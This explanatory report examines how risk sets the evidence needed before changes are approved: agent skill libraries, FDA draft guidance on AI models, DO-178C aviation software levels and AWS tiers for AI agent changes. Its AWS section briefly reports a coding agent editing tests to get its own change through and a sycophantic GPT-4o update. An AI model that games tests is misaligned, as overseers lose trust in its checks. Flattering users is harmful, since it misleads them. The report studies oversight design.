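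Zep's rules reflect part of this distinction. Only people with permission can verify results, so a company can prevent a customer's satisfaction from counting as strong evidence. Agents with separate skill libraries don't share skills by default. If a person publishes a skill to another library, it starts there as a candidate under that library's own promotion rule. This is useful only if the rule requires evidence from the new setting, because the original approval is little evidence that the skill will suit users with different needs.

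### Why systems should store rejections

A system that records only its successes may keep proposing the same bad edit. Each attempt is another chance for the edit to pass by luck, and nobody can correct for this without a count of earlier failures. SkillOpt therefore keeps a list of rejected edits. Zep records what happened to each proposal and gives the model that drafts new ones a short history. Chalef and colleagues report that such records improved later proposals in two other research systems.

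The reason for a rejection also matters, because a person may refuse a procedure that is wrong, that duplicates another or that needs a condition such as "only for existing customers". Zep distinguishes refusals by people from failed tests and from failures of the model itself, and doesn't count model failures as evidence against the proposal. FinSkillOps shows that a rejected idea can be worth revisiting. A skill for combining evidence broke a protected answer in round nine, and a second version activated unreliably in round ten. Ma and colleagues then improved how they diagnosed mistakes, and in round twelve they promoted a revised version that cut errors on its target questions from eight to two without breaking any protected answer.

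Rejections can also mislead an agent if it stores a conclusion instead of the evidence. For example, a robot that recorded "The drawer is blocked" did not try again. If it had recorded "The gripper closed without touching the handle", it would have known what to change.

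## Rules that set evidence by risk in drug regulation, aviation and cloud services

A company that lets its agents store their own procedures can decide for itself how much evidence a payment skill needs. Makers of drugs and aircraft have less freedom, because regulators expect more evidence where a mistake could do more harm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has drafted guidance for AI that applies this principle, and the aviation industry follows the software standard DO-178C. Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends a similar approach for changes to AI agents. All three schemes sort decisions into a few levels of risk and set the evidence for each level, without assigning numbers to *B* or *L*.

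### How FDA's draft guidance rates risk

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) applies when a company uses an AI model to produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It doesn't cover drug discovery, or AI that only helps with paperwork such as drafting an application. FDA proposes seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
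2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence will bear on the question.
3. Rate the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model's output is credible enough for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

The company rates model influence and decision consequence separately, and model risk rises with either. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the decision compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be, taking into account how likely that outcome is.

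Decision consequence is close to *L* in the promotion rule. Model influence is how much the decision depends on the model's evidence. The same model can therefore be high risk in one use and low risk in another. A company can also lower the model risk by gathering other evidence, even though a wrong decision would do just as much harm.

The evidence in step 4 should match the risk rating. FDA may ask for very little information about a low-risk model. For a high-risk one, it may want a full account of how the company built the model, what data it used, and how the model performed on separate test data, for example from a different clinical trial. FDA lists likelihood ratios among the suitable performance measures and wants a confidence interval for every estimate. If the model stays in use, as it might in a factory, the company should keep monitoring it and repeat some of the steps after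 a significant change.

When a person will work with the model's output, FDA wants the company to test the person and the model together. Without that test, adding a reviewer might appear to reduce the model's influence without actually doing so. For example, a company that relied on reviewers like the doctors in Biro's simulation would still depend heavily on the model.

### FDA's two examples

Drug A, a hypothetical drug, can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to predict each participant's risk from laboratory values and other measurements, and to send low-risk participants home. Model influence is high because the prediction is the only basis for the decision. The consequence is also high because a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction without proper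 treatment. The FDA therefore rates the model risk as high.

FDA's examples stop at step 3, so they don't show how accurate this model would have to be. The promotion rule offers one way to work that out. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 participants would have the reaction, and that the model labels 2 of them as low risk, along with 600 of the other 980. The odds that a participant with this label can safely go home are 300 to 1. If a reaction at home would do 1,000 times as much harm as avoiding a night in hospital does good, the odds would have to be better than 1,000 to 1, so the label alone is not enough evidence to send a participant home.

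The company could then reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, one of the remedies FDA suggests. Suppose it gives everyone with a low-risk label a blood test a few hours after the dose. The test clears 95% of people who won't have the reaction and 20% of those who will, and its errors are unrelated to the model's. On average, 570 safe participants and 0.4 unsafe ones would go home, which raises the odds to 1,425 to 1 and satisfies the rule.

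FDA's other example is Drug B, an injectable drug sold in vials that hold several doses. An AI system examines images of every vial to check how full it is. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. Because the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch before releasing it, FDA considers the AI system's influence low and rates the model risk as medium.

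That rating makes sense for faults that affect much of a batch, but less so for rare ones. If 10% of the vials are underfilled, a sample of 50 will almost certainly include at least one. If only 1% are underfilled, the chance falls to about 40%. The AI system is close to the only check for an occasional bad vial, so its influence is high. A company rating a model's influence should therefore ask which of the model's mistakes the other evidence would reveal.

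### The guidance is still a draft

Henderson notes in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* that FDA had not finalised the guidance more than a year after comments closed in April 2025. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still describes it as a draft, and FDA marks it "Not for implementation". Even a final version would be a recommendation, so companies could meet the legal requirements in another way.

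FDA has added to the draft without replacing it. In January 2026, it published ten general principles for AI in drug development, agreed with the European Medicines Agency. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* that FDA's drug centre also plans guidance on checking AI-based software in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on a possible two-axis risk framework for medical devices that use generative AI.

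It is hard to predict when the draft will become final. The commissioner who had pushed for wider use of AI and the chief AI officer have both left. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) quotes a former official who finds it unclear who now leads this work. The acting commissioner has said that AI remains a top priority. Under an executive order, FDA (2026) now calls AI "Super Intelligence", so a later version of the draft may use that term.

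Drug law already applies to some AI-generated work. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter to a Michigan company that used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records. FDA told the company that if it resumed production, an authorised person in its quality unit would have to review and clear any such documents the agents produced.

Inspectors also found that the company had sold its products without process validation, which is evidence that a manufacturing process reliably gives the intended result. The company replied that it hadn't known about this requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. A reviewer who also didn't know about the requirement could have approved every document without noticing the omission, and that approval could not have replaced the missing validation. AI was only part of the problem at this factory, where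 inspectors also saw insects and filth.

### How DO-178C sets a software level

DO-178C covers software that runs on aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* describes its contents as objectives, activities for meeting them, and the evidence that developers should produce.

The number of objectives depends on a level from A to E. According to LDRA, which sells software testing tools, developers have to analyse hazards before they develop the system. They work out how each possible failure would affect the aircraft and the people on board, and the severity of those effects determines the level. They then assign levels to the subsystems. TASKING's *DO-178C Certification* gives the example of a flight control system, which takes much more effort and money to produce than a bathroom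 smoke detector.

Rapita Systems, another tool vendor, gives these counts:

| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that require independence | Share that require independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | 46% |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | 30% |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | 13% |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | – |

The engineering software company Ansys says independence means that someone who did not produce an item has to verify it. The number of objectives more than doubles from level D to level C. From C to A, it rises by only nine, but the number that require independence rises from 8 to 33. Level A therefore involves mostly the same checks as level C, but someone else has to do many more of them. That is a sensible use of effort, though a separate person doesn't always supply independent evidence, since both people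 may work from the same faulty requirement.

Developers of level A aviation software have to rely mainly on evidence about how they designed and verified it, because measuring how often it fails would take too long. Rapita gives a maximum failure rate of one in a billion for level A, which in aviation means per hour of flight. By the formula used earlier for clean records at Meta, demonstrating that rate would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years.

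### AI-written code and machine learning on aircraft

Engineers can read and test AI-written code and compare it with its requirements, as they can with any other code. The software's level depends on what a failure would do, so it stays the same whoever wrote the code, and developers presumably have to meet the same objectives as for human-written code. AI may lower the cost of writing the code, but someone still has to produce evidence that it meets those objectives.

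Aviation regulators' recent work on AI has concentrated on aircraft systems that contain a machine-learning model. The model's behaviour comes from weights learned from data, and engineers can't trace each weight to a requirement. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) states in *Technical Discipline* that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

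The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from 2024, sets out how the agency intends to develop new methods for assuring the safety of AI. Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance* reports the agency's view that the industry had no such method. In a presentation on the roadmap, FAA (2024) lists principles that include using existing regulation as far as possible and distinguishing "learned" from "learning" AI. Evidence gathered before a learned model enters service still applies afterwards because the model is fixed, whereas a model that keeps learning can change until that evidence no longer applies.

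Researchers have since tried to construct a safety case for a demanding example, a level A system that uses machine learning to help align an aircraft with the runway. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) tries to show from explicit premises that the system is safe, which helps to identify risks that the designers still have to reduce. The US Department of Transportation sponsored the report's publication, but it is not FAA policy. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which covers research up to September 2024, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems.

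According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA proposed rules in November 2025 that set general standards for AI systems that assist or cooperate with people. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular parts of aviation.

EASA can consider individual systems in the meantime. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that the head of EASA's AI programme thought the agency might certify in early 2026 an AI-based system for detecting other aircraft, with continuous safety assessment once the system was in service.

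### AWS's three tiers for changes to AI agents

In AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, the company recommends these tiers to customers who run AI agents:

| Tier | Typical changes | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (low risk) | Minor rewording of a prompt, logging settings | Automated validation |
| 2 (medium risk) | New tool integrations, restructured prompts, adjusted model parameters | Automated validation and peer review |
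| 3 (high risk) | More autonomy, new categories of tool, a different model, altered guardrails | Automated validation and approval by several people, including a technical lead and a business owner |

Automated validation includes security scans, performance benchmarks and tests of whether the agent's behaviour has worsened. Only changes that pass all these checks reach a human reviewer.

For the 2,000 invented bug fixes, this order would spare reviewers 430 fixes, 360 of them bad. The other 70 are good fixes that no reviewer would see. A developer who believed a test was wrong would have to correct the test and resubmit the fix. But changing a test can be dangerous too, as when Microsoft's coding agent edited tests to get its own change through. AWS puts changes to guardrails in Tier 3 but doesn't assign a tier to changes to tests. Test changes probably belong in Tier 3 as well, because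 a weakened test could let many later changes through.

AWS also recommends reversing a change automatically if the agent's quality drops too far after release, and testing this procedure every quarter. This can reduce losses if the quality measure detects the harm. Users' ratings of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, did not detect its harm.

The advice on slow approvals is less convincing. If an approver doesn't respond, AWS suggests approving low-risk changes automatically and sending riskier ones to a backup approver. But low-risk (Tier 1) changes don't need an approver, so a team might apply automatic approval to medium-risk (Tier 2) changes that look harmless. The team would then promote those changes on automated checks alone, while its records would make it look as if it had followed the medium-risk procedure.

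All of this advice comes from a vendor, AWS, which recommends its own evaluation product for the automated checks. The advice includes no figures on incidents, delays or bypassed approvals among customers who have adopted the tiers.

### Who sets the level, and what a wrong level costs

The three schemes compare as follows:

| | FDA's draft | DO-178C | AWS's tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the level | The company, with feedback from FDA | Developers, through a hazard analysis | The customer's team, using its own written criteria |
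| When | Before testing the model's credibility | Before developing the system | For each change |
| Whether human approval can replace a failed check | No, but the company can add evidence or controls | No, the level's objectives still apply | No, a failed change never reaches an approver |
| Main protection against a wrong level | Early discussion with FDA | Contact with the regulator during certification | Monitoring and reversal after release |

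Human judgment still matters in all three fields. For example, if a model's credibility falls short, FDA would let the company test it more rigorously, add controls, change the modelling approach or restrict its use. People choose between these remedies, but they cannot approve the model as it stands.

People who want to promote work have a reason to rate its risk as low. FDA tries to counter this by encouraging companies to discuss the rating with it before they carry out their plans. But for some uses, such as monitoring the side effects of drugs already on sale, companies normally keep the documents and provide them if FDA asks. A mistaken rating could then go unnoticed until an inspection.

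If a mistake in the hazard analysis leads developers to assign level C to aviation software that should be level A, they can omit nine objectives and make 25 fewer verifications independent. The software could then meet every objective for its assigned level and still lack the evidence it needs. More careful testing at level C wouldn't necessarily reveal the mistake, because the tests check whether the software meets its requirements, not whether the level is right.

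AWS's tiers are probably the easiest to misjudge, because the team has to predict how a change will affect the agent. Tier 1 is for edits that can't materially alter the agent's behaviour, but changing a few words in a prompt sometimes does. For example, OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery in one night by changing its system prompt. As a safeguard, automated tests could raise the tier of an apparently minor edit and send it to a reviewer if it changed the agent's answers by more than a set amount.

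Underestimating the risk of a dangerous change usually does far more harm than overestimating the risk of a safe one. Suppose a bug fix that has passed its tests has a 15.3% chance of being bad. If a team merges it on the tests alone, believing that *L* is 5*B* when it is really 100*B*, the team loses 14.4*B* on average. If it holds back a fix for which *L* really is 5*B*, it gives up only 0.08*B* on average. A team that can't tell which value is right should therefore hold the fix for more evidence unless it is over 99% sure of the lower one.

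### Whether fixed levels are too crude

Fixed risk levels can require the same evidence for changes that carry very different risks. They can also require very different amounts of work for nearly identical systems that fall on either side of a boundary. An aviation developer whose software moves from level D to level C, for example, has to meet 36 more objectives, even if the likely harm is only slightly greater.

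Strict levels can also require heavy approval processes, which AWS warns slow down routine work and lead people to bypass them in emergencies. Amazon made the change behind its larger outage in March without formal approval.

Scoring each change, as Meta's risk model does, can make finer distinctions than assigning levels based on severity. But such a model needs many past failures to learn from. The maker of a new drug or aircraft has few or none, and must decide which parts need the most care before anyone dies. Severity levels can be set before the first failure because they require only an understanding of what a failure would do, though that understanding can be wrong.

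Setting the level early also makes it harder to lower the standard later. Once a company has paid for a system and wants to use it, the evidence it already has can start to look sufficient. FDA's procedure makes a lowered standard easier to detect, because the company has to write its plan before carrying it out and then report any departures. A regulator or auditor can compare the plan with the report without judging the model from scratch.

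Fixed risk levels cost more than light checks for everything, but much less than the strictest checks for everything. For example, the makers of an aircraft's bathroom smoke detector don't have to treat it like a flight control system. Levels are also crude, but a team can partly correct this by using the fixed level as a minimum and letting a risk score add checks to changes that look unusually risky. If the score could also remove checks, an error in it could cancel the protection that the level was meant to give.

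None of these arguments shows that a particular set of levels is drawn in the right place. FDA's examples are hypothetical, and AWS reports no results. Commercial flying is very safe, but DO-178C is only one of many possible reasons. A team that uses tiers for AI agents could test its boundaries by fully reviewing a random sample of Tier 1 changes. If careful reviewers found no serious faults in 300 of them, the true rate of serious faults would probably be below 1%. That rate might be acceptable for a logging setting but not for an agent that handles payments.
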